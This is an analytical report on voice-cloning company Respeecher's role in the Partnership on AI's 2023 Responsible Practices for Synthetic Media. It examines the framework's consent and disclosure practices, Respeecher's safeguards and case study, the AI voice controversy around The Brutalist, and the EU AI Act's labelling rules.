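# Respeecher and the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

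## How Respeecher became a launch partner in February 2023

Respeecher is a company in Kyiv, Ukraine, that uses AI to clone voices, producing speech that sounds like a particular person. On 27 February 2023, the Partnership on AI (PAI) published "Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media", a set of voluntary guidelines that it calls the Framework for short. PAI is a nonprofit whose partners are companies, media organisations, universities and civil society groups. Synthetic media are images, sound or video that someone has generated or modified, commonly with AI, and that can often pass as authentic. Respeecher and nine other organisations backed the Framework on the day it was published, which made them its launch partners.

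### The company and its technology

Alex Serdiuk, Dmytro Bielievtsov and Grant Reaber founded Respeecher in early 2018. Bielievtsov and a small team had earlier won a hackathon with the idea of using machine learning to make one voice sound like another. Filmmakers, mostly Ukrainian, then told the founders that they could not control the performance of the synthetic voices they had tried. The company had its first Hollywood film in 2019, according to *Ask Me Anything (AMA) with Respeecher CEO Alex Serdiuk, Part IV* (Serdiuk, 2023).

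The filmmakers' complaint explains why the founders chose speech-to-speech conversion, which takes a recorded human performance and converts it to another person's voice. In text-to-speech, the more familiar kind of synthetic voice, a model reads out typed text. Bielievtsov, the chief technology officer, said in Heroku's podcast *The Technical Side of Deep Fakes* that some text-to-speech models sound good and even emotional, but that a director can hardly steer them because typed text is a poor way to ask for a particular intonation.

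Engineers first collect recordings of the actor who will perform the lines and of the person whose voice the audience will hear. Bielievtsov said in Science Friday's radio interview *How To Digitally Recreate Darth Vader's Voice From A War Zone* (2022) that 20 to 30 minutes of clean studio sound is enough for the second person. If the tapes are old or noisy, the team prefers an hour or two, from which it may salvage half an hour. The engineers then train a neural network on the difference between the two voices. Serdiuk explained in Heroku's *The Ethical Side of Deep Fakes* that the actor then records the lines and the network converts them, which takes minutes.

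The conversion keeps the actor's words, intonation, emotion and degree of whispering or projection. It replaces small habits of pronunciation, such as an unusual S, and the timbre, which depends partly on the shape of the speaker's mouth. At the time of the Heroku podcast it could not convert accents, so a British actor performing an American voice would produce a mixture. The actor therefore still has to supply the performance, but the owner of the voice may never have spoken a word of the result, which is why consent matters so much.

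The method could take a lot of work, as it did for a short film about Richard Nixon. In 2019 Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, artists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began making a video of Nixon delivering "In Event of Moon Disaster", a speech that William Safire had written in case the Apollo 11 astronauts never came home. The actor Lewis D. Wheeler spent days in a studio repeating hundreds of snippets of Nixon's speeches, each a few seconds long, and matching their rhythm and intonation. FlowingData's *Making a convincing deepfake* (2020) quotes his description from MIT Technology Review. Respeecher trained its system on the material and converted an actor's reading of the moon speech into Nixon's voice, while a second company, Canny AI, altered the picture. The project took more than half a year, according to Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster'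 Speech and an Information Ecosystem*.

Nixon had died in 1994 and could not consent to any of this, whereas James Earl Jones authorised the use of his archived recordings when Respeecher recreated his Darth Vader for the 2022 series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. The company's own rule treated the two cases differently. Its ethics statement already banned deceptive uses, and it had pledged never to use the voice of a private person or an actor without permission, but it had made an exception for historical figures in "a handful" of demonstrations, as TNW's *Ukrainian whose startup de-aged Luke Skywalker on stopping deepfake disinformation* (2022) reported. That article appeared eight months before the Framework, so Respeecher had already announced the consent rule that it later described as an application of the Framework.

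Respeecher sells its technology in two ways. Studios commission custom work, in which Respeecher trains a model for a particular voice and keeps the code in-house. In the Heroku podcast, Bielievtsov described this as a safeguard in itself, since a known studio is very unlikely to abuse a voice. Respeecher also runs the Voice Marketplace, a self-service website for people with small budgets. In *Respeecher Voice Marketplace Empowers Small Content Creators to Build Hollywood-Grade Projects*, Grubina (2021) pitched it at producers who could not afford professional dubbing. Ovsiienko (2024) writes that a customer subscribes, uploads a recording and picks one of more than 100 ready-made voices.

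Self-service removes the safeguard Bielievtsov had relied on, because Respeecher no longer knows each customer the way it knows a film studio. The remaining safeguard, according to Respeecher's *FAQ*, is that customers can convert speech into a particular person's voice only on a custom plan and with the voice owner's permission. This is a sensible design if the company enforces it, but the only evidence for it here is the company's own statement.

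### Why PAI took up synthetic media

A group of large technology companies, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, set up PAI in 2016 to work out good practice for AI. In 2018, PAI formed an expert group on AI and the media, co-chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who document abuses on video.

The work widened in May 2019, when PAI, the BBC and WITNESS held a workshop in London for newsrooms, technology companies and researchers. In *Protecting Public Discourse from AI-Generated Mis/Disinformation*, Leibowicz, Ellis and Gregory (2019) described the cases that worried the organisers: a fabricated video that spreads across a social network, fake audio that a newsroom takes for evidence, and machine-written comments in such volume that they sway opinion. First Draft, an organisation that worked against misinformation, recalled that a video of the American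 politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her look drunk, had gone viral a week before the workshop. Slowing a video down takes no AI, and the participants often discussed such cruder manipulation too. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), PAI added two more reasons for starting when it did: AI-generated intimate images were already victimising women, and newsrooms feared that people would dismiss their genuine material as fake.

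In September 2019 the Partnership on AI announced a steering committee to direct this work. Its members included the BBC, the Canadian public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and WITNESS, which all became launch partners in 2023. The committee's first job was to oversee a competition for software that detects AI-made video. The Framework would address the people who make and spread synthetic media, rather than detect fakes after they were made.

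### A year of drafting

PAI began the drafting project in March 2022. Partnership on AI's *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* called the planned document a "Synthetic Media Code of Conduct" and named WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft as its leaders. That same month, a fake video circulated online in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Serdiuk told TNW that it was too badly made to convince anyone. By the summer, PAI had held seven group meetings and more than 25 sessions with individual organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). It then took public comments until 9 September.

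By PAI's final count, more than 100 contributors and more than 50 organisations took part in the year-long process. The organisations included startups, social media platforms, newsrooms, human rights groups and universities. Legislators and regulators were largely absent. Claire Leibowicz, who ran the project as PAI's head of AI and media integrity, said in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* (2024) that policymakers did not actively take part in the drafting, although PAI hoped they would read the result.

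PAI softened the text between the summer and the launch. The draft, Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), listed commitments in the first person plural. Companies that build the tools would publish a policy on their use and "adhere to, enforce, and report on" it. The final text, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), turns the commitments into recommendations, and builders publish a policy that they "seek to enforce". It also drops the platforms' duty to report publicly on how much synthetic content they detect and how often their detection is wrong.

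The change most relevant to a voice-cloning company was to the provision on consent. PAI's draft called for anyone creating synthetic media to ensure informed consent from the people it imitates, but the final text instead calls for creators to be open about how they obtained consent, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive ends. That exception could matter a good deal to Respeecher, since much of its business is film and television. PAI did tighten some other wording. In the draft, it had told news publishers not to pass on unattributed synthetic media "with the intent to deceive", but in the final text it dropped the question of intent and required clear labels. Neither version names the participants who asked for any of these changes.

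Most of what is known about Respeecher's part in drafting the Framework comes from the company itself. In *Respeecher Champions Ethical Synthetic Media with PAI's Responsible Practices Framework*, Anna Bulakh (2023), the company's head of ethics and partnerships, writes that Respeecher played "an important role", joined workshops and worked on the document itself. The post also credits her with leading the effort. There is no particular reason to doubt that she attended and commented, but it is unclear how much the company changed the Framework, since PAI attributed no passage to Respeecher or any other launch partner.

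### The ten launch partners

PAI named the ten launch partners in *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, a press release that included a statement from each. The partners fall into five groups.

| Kind of organisation | Launch partners | What they brought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic media startups | D-ID, Respeecher, Synthesia | Direct experience of selling tools that imitate people's faces and voices |
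| Larger technology companies | Adobe, OpenAI | Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, a network of over 900 members working on records of where media comes from; OpenAI's experience of releasing image generators to the public |
| Platforms | Bumble, TikTok | The position of services whose users upload the content; for Bumble, a dating app, a focus on AI harms to women |
| Public broadcasters | BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada | Editorial standards and a concern for trust in news |
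| Human rights group | WITNESS | Threats that communities at risk had described to it |

Seven of the ten launch partners are companies, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada are public broadcasters, and WITNESS is a nonprofit. MIT Technology Review introduced them as "a group of 10 companies", in a passage that The Eponymous Pickle's *How to Create, Release, and Share Generative AI Responsibly* (2023) reproduces. WITNESS, whose interests differ from a vendor's, had gathered its evidence in workshops in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the United States. The day after the launch, it wrote in *Building Human Rights Oriented Guidelines for Synthetic Media* (2023) that the Framework "is not a legal framework" and does not replace legislation or other means of enforcement.

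Leibowicz told the Content Authenticity Initiative that PAI wanted the launch partners to be a balance of those who build the tools, create with them and distribute the results. Microsoft was not among the ten, although PAI had named it as one of the leaders of the drafting. It joined later, as did Google and Meta, according to the nonprofit Meedan. Meedan joined in a further group of five, which brought the number of supporters, PAI's word for all the organisations that have formally joined, to 18.

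Respeecher calls itself a "founding partner", which can only refer to the Framework and means the same as launch partner. The phrase can mislead because Respeecher did not help to found PAI, which is two years older than the company. Bulakh wrote that the company works with PAI "as a founding partner", and Respeecher's *From Principles to Practice* (2024) repeated the phrase a year later.

### What joining required

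A supporter commits to taking part in PAI's "community of practice", a group of organisations that discuss how to apply the Framework, and to contributing a case example or analysis each year that explores the Framework in its own technology or products. The Framework states that PAI "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Framework's website, describes the document as "like a constitution, not a set of laws".

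Comparing the document to a constitution overstates its force a little, because courts can usually enforce a constitution. A supporter could fully carry out both duties without changing anything it sells. The recommendations, including those on consent and labels, remain suggestions, and the public learns how a supporter applies them mainly from the case study the supporter writes about itself. Still, the case study is a real, if modest, obligation. It puts a company's account of its practice on the record, where others can compare it with what the company does.

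In the launch release, Serdiuk said that the industry must make synthetic speech widely available and also "find the most effective ways to control it". He said of Respeecher's contribution, "It's not just a privilege – it's our responsibility." The statement commits the company to the idea of responsible use and to working on it with others in the industry, but it contains no specific practice, deadline or measure that anyone could later use to show that the company had fallen short.

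Six weeks later Bulakh was more definite, writing on the company's blog that Respeecher intended to incorporate the guidelines into the Voice Marketplace. This is the more useful of the two promises because it concerns the product through which strangers get access to the technology. But Bulakh gave no date, and Respeecher did not have to keep the promise to remain a supporter.

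## What the Framework asks of builders, creators and distributors

The guidelines that Bulakh promised to build into the Voice Marketplace consist of 20 numbered practices in four sections, plus a list of 14 harms. They cover realistic images, sound and video. The Partnership on AI left out synthetic text, which the 2022 draft had included in its definition, but says the practices may be of some use there too. It set no threshold for realism, because that depends on the audience, and it accepts that even crude fakes can do harm, as in intimate image abuse. It also set aside copyright and the future of work, which an actor might reasonably consider the main issues in commercial voice cloning.

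PAI described the Framework as a living document and planned to review it every year. In August 2026, the version on PAI's website still had the same 20 practices, with a few trivial wording changes. PAI has published newer advice in separate documents, so supporters are still backing the text of February 2023.

### Three roles

PAI divides the practices by role, and one organisation can have several roles at once.

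| Role | Who has it | Practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Builders, creators and distributors alike | 1–3 |
| Builders | Toolmakers, startups, open-source developers, academic researchers, social media platforms, app stores | 4–9 |
| Creators | Anyone from a large producer to a hobbyist, including people who commission or direct the work | 10–11 |
| All distributors | Publishers, broadcasters and platforms | 12–13 |
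| Active distributors | Broadcasters and other media organisations that mostly host their own content | 14–17 |
| Passive distributors | Platforms that mostly host other people's content | 18–20 |

Under practices 1 to 3, everyone should work together on research, education and policy to counter harmful uses, help establish which uses are harmful, and pursue "reasonable mitigation strategies" when someone causes harm. PAI lists six techniques, including portraying a real person as saying things they never said, and holds that each can be used responsibly or harmfully. This is the right approach for voice cloning, because a ban on that technique would have ruled out even the Darth Vader lines that James Earl Jones authorised.

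Much then depends on what counts as harm. Several of the 14 harms could involve a cloned voice: impersonating someone to gain information or privileges, deceptive phone calls, fraud, extortion, and misleading voters. Only one of the 14, intimate or sexual content, depends on whether the person consented. A film that used an actor's voice without permission, but didn't defame the actor or mislead anyone, would be hard to match to any of them. PAI does not present the list as complete, so a supporter could still treat such a film as harmful.

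### Direct and indirect disclosure

Many of the practices concern disclosure, which means revealing that media are synthetic. Direct disclosure is a notice that the audience sees or hears. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) describes its use in a BBC documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous that used AI to hide members' faces. The narrator told viewers at the start that the film contained synthetic media, and a caption appeared with each altered face. A radio programme could not use captions, so a listener who tuned in late would miss a spoken notice given at the start.

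Indirect disclosure is a signal in the file itself. For example, Bulakh (2024) reports in *Respeecher Implements Content Credentials for Voice Marketplace to Combat Synthetic Speech Misuse* that Respeecher's servers automatically sign each piece of speech they generate for the Voice Marketplace. The downloaded file's metadata record that Respeecher converted the voice, and GlobalSign, which issues digital certificates, vouches for the signature. The listener hears nothing unusual. The record did not name the customer, although Respeecher planned to let customers add their names.

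Respeecher's record follows C2PA, an open technical standard that PAI mentions as an example in several practices. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. According to C2PA (2025), a record has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as that somebody created or edited it. A claim connects these statements to the signer, and a digital signature seals the record. One compulsory assertion ties the record to the file, typically through a code that software computes from the file's data. If anyone alters the audio afterwards, the code no longer matches and the record becomes invalid. Software that checks the record also looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates. According to slides by C2PA (2024), common audio formats such as MP3 and WAV can carry such a record.

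A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer's statements are true. The record is also easy to lose, because social media platforms routinely strip or corrupt it when they change a file's quality or resolution, as C2PA acknowledges. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and hide a watermark in the sound, so that software can find the copy. Bulakh wrote in 2024 that hiding watermarks in audio without damaging it was still a largely unsolved problem. She also expected people to become suspicious of files without a record, which could only work if most genuine recordings had one.

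The Framework lists watermarks under direct disclosure, which is confusing because many are imperceptible. Partnership on AI's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods* later separated watermarks that people can see or hear from hidden ones that only a detector can find. If everyone has the detector, more people can check a file, but forgers can also use it to learn how to evade detection.

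### The duties and their limits

The Framework lists six practices for builders. They should tell users what their tools can do and what the risks are (practice 4), "take steps" to provide ways of disclosing (5), and "make best efforts" to apply indirect disclosure when they prepare data, train models and write software (6). They should support research into which data the industry ought to share (7) and "take steps" towards technology with detectable output and lasting disclosure (8). They should also publish a policy on ethical use and try to enforce it (9).

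These phrases are loose enough that a voice-cloning company could test a watermark, find that it spoiled the sound, give up, and still argue that it had made its best efforts. Some of the looseness is fair, because PAI notes in practice 6 that durable disclosure is an open research problem, and a firm promise to do something nobody can do would be worthless. That reason does not explain practice 7. PAI's draft had builders commit to sharing relevant data from their tools with people working on detection, which they could have done at the time. The final text has them support research on the subject instead.

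Practice 6 is probably the most useful of the builders' practices, because distributors depend on it. TikTok and Bumble both told the Partnership on AI (PAI) that they could identify synthetic content more easily if builders marked it at the source. PAI still cared about this in 2026, when the European Union was drafting a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, PAI objected that a later draft had dropped model-level marking, which had broad support from key companies in 2023. It conceded that requiring such marking could burden small companies and open-source developers.

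The Framework has only two practices for creators. Under practice 10, they should be open about how they obtained consent, how they think about ethical use, and what synthetic content can and cannot do. Under practice 11, they should disclose synthetic elements, especially if knowing about them would change how people perceive the content, and should use whatever disclosure tools the builder provides. Practice 11 has no exception for art, but it lets creators choose direct or indirect disclosure according to context. A studio could therefore put a signed record in the file, tell the audience nothing, and still say that it had followed the practice. The Partnership on AI later advised that creative work should carry labels too, and said that a future version needed, among other things, a clearer threshold for direct disclosure.

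Distributors should disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it (12) and publish a policy on synthetic media (13). Broadcasters and other active distributors should act promptly when they find they have unknowingly distributed something harmful (14), label synthetic media clearly enough that no reasonable viewer could mistake it for real (15), and work towards recording the origin of all their material, synthetic or not (16). Platforms should look for harmful synthetic media through "reasonable" technical methods, user reports and staff (18), then label, demote or remove what they know to be harmful (19). They should also teach users what the platform allows (20).

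Practices 12 and 19 apply only to synthetic media that a distributor knows about, so they require little of a platform that rarely detects any. The draft included a reporting duty that would have exposed such a platform, but PAI dropped it.

### Consent

On its website, the Partnership on AI lists consent, disclosure and transparency as the Framework's three core concepts. But only practices 10 and 17 mention consent, and neither applies to builders.

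Under practice 10, creators should be open with their audience about how they received informed consent from the subjects of manipulated content, with an exception for "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". Read strictly, this only asks creators to explain how they got consent, so a creator who never asked for it has nothing to explain. PAI surely assumed that creators would ask, but it dropped the draft's instruction to do so from the final text. The exception is also ambiguous, because it could excuse a filmmaker either from explaining how they obtained consent or from obtaining it at all. PAI does not define "reasonable".

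WITNESS's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide when creating synthetic media?* tested these clauses on a real project. The military junta that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 killed or abducted thousands of people and gave hundreds of their children to other families. The artist Santiago Barros took photographs of the missing parents from a public archive and used the image generator Midjourney to merge them into portraits of the children as adults. He posted 255 items on Instagram, and only a few hashtags indicated the use of AI. According to press reports, he had asked neither the grandmothers' organisation that ran the archive nor any other relatives.

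WITNESS admired the artist's aims and knew of no harm from the project, but it worried that people might mistake the portraits for real likenesses, which could hinder the search for the children. It found the Framework sufficient to conclude that the artist, Instagram and the builder had all disclosed too little. It accepted that art needs an exception on consent, but wanted PAI to recommend seeking consent anyway when a real person's likeness is involved.

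Practice 17 is much stronger. Active distributors should "ensure" that the creator and the people depicted have given informed consent to distribution, even if they had already consented to the content being made. The practice makes no exception for art or news. Taken literally, it would stop a broadcaster from showing a fake video of a politician to debunk it, although practice 15 allows reporting on harmful fakes with clear labels. PAI is unlikely to have intended this. Its draft also applied a similar duty to platforms, but the final text limits it to active distributors.

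The Framework therefore distributes duties oddly for voice cloning. Its firmest consent practice applies to the broadcaster, which comes in when the work is finished, while the company that trains a model on a person's voice has no consent practice to follow as a builder. WITNESS thought the builder practices were adequate on consent for the Argentine case. That view is reasonable for a general image generator, because its maker cannot know whose photographs users will upload. But a company that clones a particular voice knows whose voice it is and could ask for that person's consent before training the model.

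Respeecher's duties therefore depend on how it sells. In custom work for a studio, it performs the conversion itself, so it is arguably a creator as well as a builder, and practice 10 applies. On the Voice Marketplace, the customer is the creator and Respeecher is mainly a builder, so no practice on consent applies to it in the part of its business where it knows its customers least. Respeecher has its own consent rules and can cover consent in a policy under practice 9, but the Partnership on AI does not specify that such a policy must do so. In its 2025 recommendations, which are not part of the Framework, the Partnership sensibly calls on builders to seek consent, even for publicly available data.

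Speech-to-speech conversion is also hard to fit into the Framework's categories because it involves two people, the performer and the owner of the voice. The owner is clearly a subject of the recording, but PAI does not settle whether the performer is a subject, a creator or neither.

### A worked example: a dead actor's voice

Suppose a film studio hires a voice-cloning company to recreate the voice of an actor who died decades ago. A broadcaster airs the film, and viewers post clips of it on a social platform.

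The company is a builder and, because it produces the finished lines, probably a creator too. The studio is a creator because it commissioned them. Under practices 5 and 6, the company should offer the studio a means of disclosure and try to embed a signal in the audio, such as a C2PA record. Once an editor mixes the voice with music and effects, as is ordinary in filmmaking, the record no longer matches the sound, and the studio's software would have to write a new one that lists the voice track as a component.

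Practice 11 applies to both companies and suggests that the audience should be told the voice is synthetic, since viewers might otherwise believe the actor recorded the lines while alive. PAI does not settle which company should tell them, or whether a line in the closing credits is enough.

Consent is harder. If the actor had left written permission, the studio could explain that under practice 10. If not, the Framework has no provision for relatives or an estate to consent on the actor's behalf. WITNESS pointed out this gap and suggested approaching the family or the estate. D-ID, a launch partner that makes AI video, had done so when it digitally recreated victims of domestic violence, and the families helped to write the scripts. The Partnership on AI adopted the idea in 2025, when it advised builders and creators to consult next of kin, estates or advocacy organisations. It did not explain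 what to do if the heirs disagree, or if they accept the voice but object to the lines. In any case, the studio could invoke the artistic exception and disclose nothing about consent.

The broadcaster has no such option. Under practice 15, it should label the film clearly, and a notice in the closing credits may not be enough. Under practice 17, it should also ensure that the person depicted agreed to the distribution. It cannot do this if the actor did not give permission while alive, even if the family is willing. Even written permission might not be enough if it covered making the recording but not broadcasting it. The studio can therefore follow the Framework and still make a film that the broadcaster cannot show without departing from it. A sensible broadcaster would presumably accept the estate's agreement, but it would be relying on its own judgement rather than on the Framework's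 text.

The clips reach the platform without the credits, and quite possibly without the signed record. Under practice 12, the platform should disclose that the voice is synthetic if it confidently detects this, but it may well not detect it. Practice 19 applies only if the clip is harmful and the platform knows it. A clip that presents a line from the script as the actor's real political opinion could qualify as disinformation about an individual. If the family asks the platform to remove an accurate, harmless clip because they dislike hearing the voice, no practice requires the platform to agree.

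## Respeecher's 2024 case study: consent, moderation and labels in creative work

In March 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) published the case study it required from Respeecher as a supporter of the Framework, along with one from each of the other nine launch partners and one of its own. PAI's *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* describes these as the first collection of in-depth cases on reducing the risks of synthetic media. Respeecher's case study examined whether a voice-cloning startup can keep people from misusing its product. According to the summary in PAI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*, the company relied on consent and content moderation, and found disclosure in creative work the hardest part.

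### What PAI required

Partnership on AI set the questions in advance in its *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template*. Each supporter had to explain its role, the challenge it had faced and the harm that could have resulted. It had to name the kinds of disclosure it used, describe how it obtained informed consent, and report any challenge it had not overcome. It also had to say whether it could measure how well its disclosure worked and, if so, how it defined success.

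The question about measurement is good because a label that most viewers miss achieves little, and a company can only find out whether viewers notice its label by testing. But a supporter could answer that it had no way of measuring, and PAI told organisations to choose only the principles that applied to their case. PAI did not ask how often people had misused a product, how many customers a company had turned away or how many complaints it had received.

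The results were uneven. The Partnership on AI (PAI) praised OpenAI for describing how it had changed course on detecting AI-written text. Synthesia, which makes AI video, sorted content into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and grey-zone categories, and gave grey-zone examples from sexual health and cryptocurrency. PAI said it had pushed the participants "emphatically" for more detail.

In its April 2024 article on the case, Respeecher names no project that it refused and no misuse that it discovered. It gives no figures for recordings checked or accounts suspended, and does not mention measuring whether listeners notice its labels. PAI's summary has no figures either. Respeecher lists finished work, including the voices of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, the Hawkwind singer Robert Calvert and the American football coach Vince Lombardi. All three died long before Respeecher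 existed, so permission presumably came from heirs or estates, but the company does not say who gave it.

### The safeguards, step by step

The first safeguard is the explicit permission that Respeecher's *Ethics & Public Policies* page, as of December 2025, requires for every voice replication, in an agreement that both sides sign. The company also promises to seek the voice owner's consent for every project, so an actor's consent to one film would not cover the next. This goes well beyond what the Framework asks of builders. The page does not specify who can sign the agreement if the voice owner has died.

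Respeecher then assesses the project itself. It promises to accept only work that meets its ethical guidelines, and to put doubts about a project's aims ahead of profit. It doesn't give criteria that a studio could check a script against, or an example of a project that failed the assessment.

The Voice Marketplace prevents much misuse by limiting customers to a list of ready-made voices, so they cannot clone, for example, a former colleague. They can still make a ready-made voice say almost anything, including things the person behind it would hate, so Respeecher also needs moderation. Under Respeecher's *Voice Marketplace Terms of Use* (2024), the company may listen to the recordings customers produce and immediately suspend an account for breaking the rules. After closing an account, it may require the customer to take down files already posted elsewhere.

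Respeecher is not obliged to use these powers, and it does not commit to checking any particular share of the recordings. Its *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated on 1 September 2026, gives unsure customers an email address for questions but has no complaints procedure for people who discover a clone of their own voice.

The policy is stricter than the Framework about satire. Customers may not reproduce the voice of a public figure, celebrity or politician for any purpose without written authorisation from that person and from Respeecher. PAI exempts reasonable satire from practice 10, and in its analysis of the cases it advised creators to consider how powerful and public their target is. Respeecher's rule is defensible for a company that clones voices, because a convincing recording can easily lose its comic context when shared, but it also lets politicians block satire that uses their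 cloned voices. Read literally, it would also rule out cloning the voices of dead celebrities who left no written authorisation, although studio contracts presumably deal with that separately.

The last safeguard is disclosure. The ethics page mentions audio watermarks as well as metadata, and the policy forbids customers from removing either. In 2024, Bulakh called hidden audio watermarks a largely unsolved problem, and Respeecher gives no test results showing it has since solved it. In custom work, the company gives creators labelling tools and lets them decide how and when to disclose, so a studio could apparently choose to tell the audience nothing.

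The ethics page also says that Respeecher "is integrating" PAI's guidelines into the Voice Marketplace. It still said this more than two and a half years after Bulakh announced the plan.

### Labels and immersion

Respeecher struggled with direct disclosure. In a passage the Partnership on AI quotes, the company wrote that openly labelling a character's voice as synthetic "may detract from the user experience", and that creators feared for "narrative immersion or artistic expression". A drama works partly because viewers forget they are watching actors, and a caption about the voice would remind them. In an audiobook, somebody would have to speak the label aloud. The Framework had no guidance on how to balance disclosure against the audience's experience, and Respeecher asked what the best practice would be.

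This is a problem for labels inside the work, but much less so for labels outside it. A line in the credits, a note on a streaming service or a sentence in the press material doesn't interrupt the work, and filmmakers already credit stunt performers without making the stunts less convincing. Respeecher also has a commercial reason to prefer discreet labels. Its article describes clients who want to blur the distinction between human and synthetic voices.

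PAI replied that creators should label artistic work by default, because it can also do unintended harm, but that the labels should suit the work. One example was the BBC's film about Alcoholics Anonymous, which used a spoken notice and captions. The other was *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about the persecution of gay people in the Russian republic. Its makers altered people's faces to protect them and marked each altered person with a halo, which made the label part of the film's style.

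Both examples are documentaries that altered the faces of people who needed anonymity, so they are little help in labelling a cloned voice in a drama. A halo has no obvious equivalent in sound, and a tone under every synthetic line would be very hard to listen to. PAI listed guidance on labelling different kinds of creative work among its plans for revising the Framework, but has not yet added it.

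A label also depends on the audience understanding it. CBC/Radio-Canada considered using AI to hide a news source's identity but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences were not yet familiar enough with synthetic media. It was also unhappy with how little responsibility the software provider took. The BBC did not see its viewers' unfamiliarity as an obstacle.

By June 2025, PAI had case studies from 18 supporters and used them to write new recommendations. It advised prominent labels for high-risk content and subtle indicators for lower-risk material. It asked for creative forms of disclosure that improve a work, again using the halo as its example. On consent, it said builders and creators should also consult civil society groups about possible harm. It also asked organisations to test how audiences respond to labels and to publish regular compliance reports, which would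 provide the kind of figures missing from Respeecher's account.

Sorting content by risk is more useful to a studio than the 2023 text, because a dead singer's voice in an advertisement and a corrected vowel in a drama would no longer need the same label. But PAI left the industry to agree on which edits are material enough to disclose, and a dispute five months earlier had shown how hard that would be.

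### A later test: *The Brutalist*

*The Brutalist*, directed by Brady Corbet, stars Adrien Brody as László Tóth, a Hungarian-Jewish architect who survives the Holocaust and emigrates to the United States. Brody and his co-star Felicity Jones speak some of their lines in Hungarian. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, is a native speaker and wanted pronunciation so good that Hungarians would notice nothing. He explained in RedShark News' *Why Oscar contender The Brutalist was shot on VistaVision* that the team first asked the actors to re-record the difficult sounds and then tried other actors. Neither worked, so the team turned to Respeecher.

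The team recorded Brody and Jones, and Jancsó added his own voice as a guide to the pronunciation. Speech-to-speech conversion tends to keep the performer's accent. This is usually a weakness, but here it allowed the team to give Brody's voice a Hungarian's vowels.

Accounts differ on how much the team changed. Jancsó said that most of the actors' Hungarian dialogue "has a part of me talking in there", and that there was too much of it to edit by hand in the time available. TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI* reported that only one passage was changed, about two minutes long, where the audience hears Tóth's letter to his wife. Corbet said in a statement that the team had refined "certain vowels and letters" in Hungarian and had changed no English. Jancsó's account is better evidence of how much was changed, because he worked on the sound and spoke on the record, while TheWrap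 gives no source for its figure.

The production seems to have handled consent properly. RedShark reported that Brody and Jones were "fully onboard", and the third voice was Jancsó's own. Neither actor confirmed this in the article, but the film's critics objected that Brody might win an Oscar for a performance that AI had improved, not that anyone had taken his voice.

Disclosure went much worse. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2024, and Brody won a Golden Globe for it in early January 2025. According to *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?*, Jancsó was the first to discuss the film's use of AI. His interview came out after the Golden Globes on a film technology website, in a long article mainly about an old camera format. The interviewer, Adrian Pennington, wrote in RedShark News' *The Brutalist and the ongoing debate about the role of AI* that he had known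 the AI was headline news and had deliberately placed it far down in the article so that it would not overshadow the film.

People took about a week to notice. Users of a Reddit forum for predicting Oscar winners then called for the film's disqualification, the Hollywood trade press and The Guardian covered the story, and Corbet issued his statement on the Monday. Brody still won the Oscar, one of three the film received from ten nominations. But Hannan, in a Duke University blog series on AI and film, expected the controversy to remain part of the film's legacy.

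The film's defenders argued that none of this was new. Jancsó pointed out that an editor can replace individual sounds by hand in ordinary audio software. RedShark noted that Rami Malek won an Oscar as Freddie Mercury for a performance that combined several vocal tracks. These are fair arguments against disqualifying the film, but they do not justify failing to disclose the use of AI. Knowing about the AI clearly changed how people perceived the work, and under practice 11 disclosure matters most in such cases. The filmmakers had not joined the Framework, but Respeecher, which did part of the work, had.

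Whether the edit was material depends on who is watching. Most viewers speak no Hungarian and would not have heard the difference, but people voting on an acting award might reasonably want to know. *Emilia Pérez*, from the same awards season, is a harder case because its makers apparently used Respeecher to extend Karla Sofía Gascón's singing range, which is difficult to describe as correcting a few letters.

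*The Brutalist* also partly answers the question in Respeecher's case study. A caption during the Hungarian lines would have been absurd, but a sentence in the production notes before the Venice festival would not have broken any viewer's immersion. Respeecher later came close to this view in *Adrien Brody & The Brutalist* (2025). The company regretted that the details had come out in "a niche technical interview", and it advised filmmakers not only to add a footnote to the credits but also to explain in interviews what they used and why.

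This is a real change from 2024, when the company worried mainly about labels that reveal too much, but it is still only advice to clients. Respeecher does not say whether it asked the makers of *The Brutalist* to disclose anything, or whether it would make disclosure a condition of working with future studios.

### The EU's rule for artistic deepfakes

Labelling is now a legal requirement in the European Union, where Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. AI-generated or altered images, video and audio, including deepfakes, must carry clear labels and machine-readable markings, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

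The Act divides responsibilities much as the Framework does. Providers, who are roughly PAI's builders, mark the output so that software can recognise it. Deployers, who use the system, tell the audience when content is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

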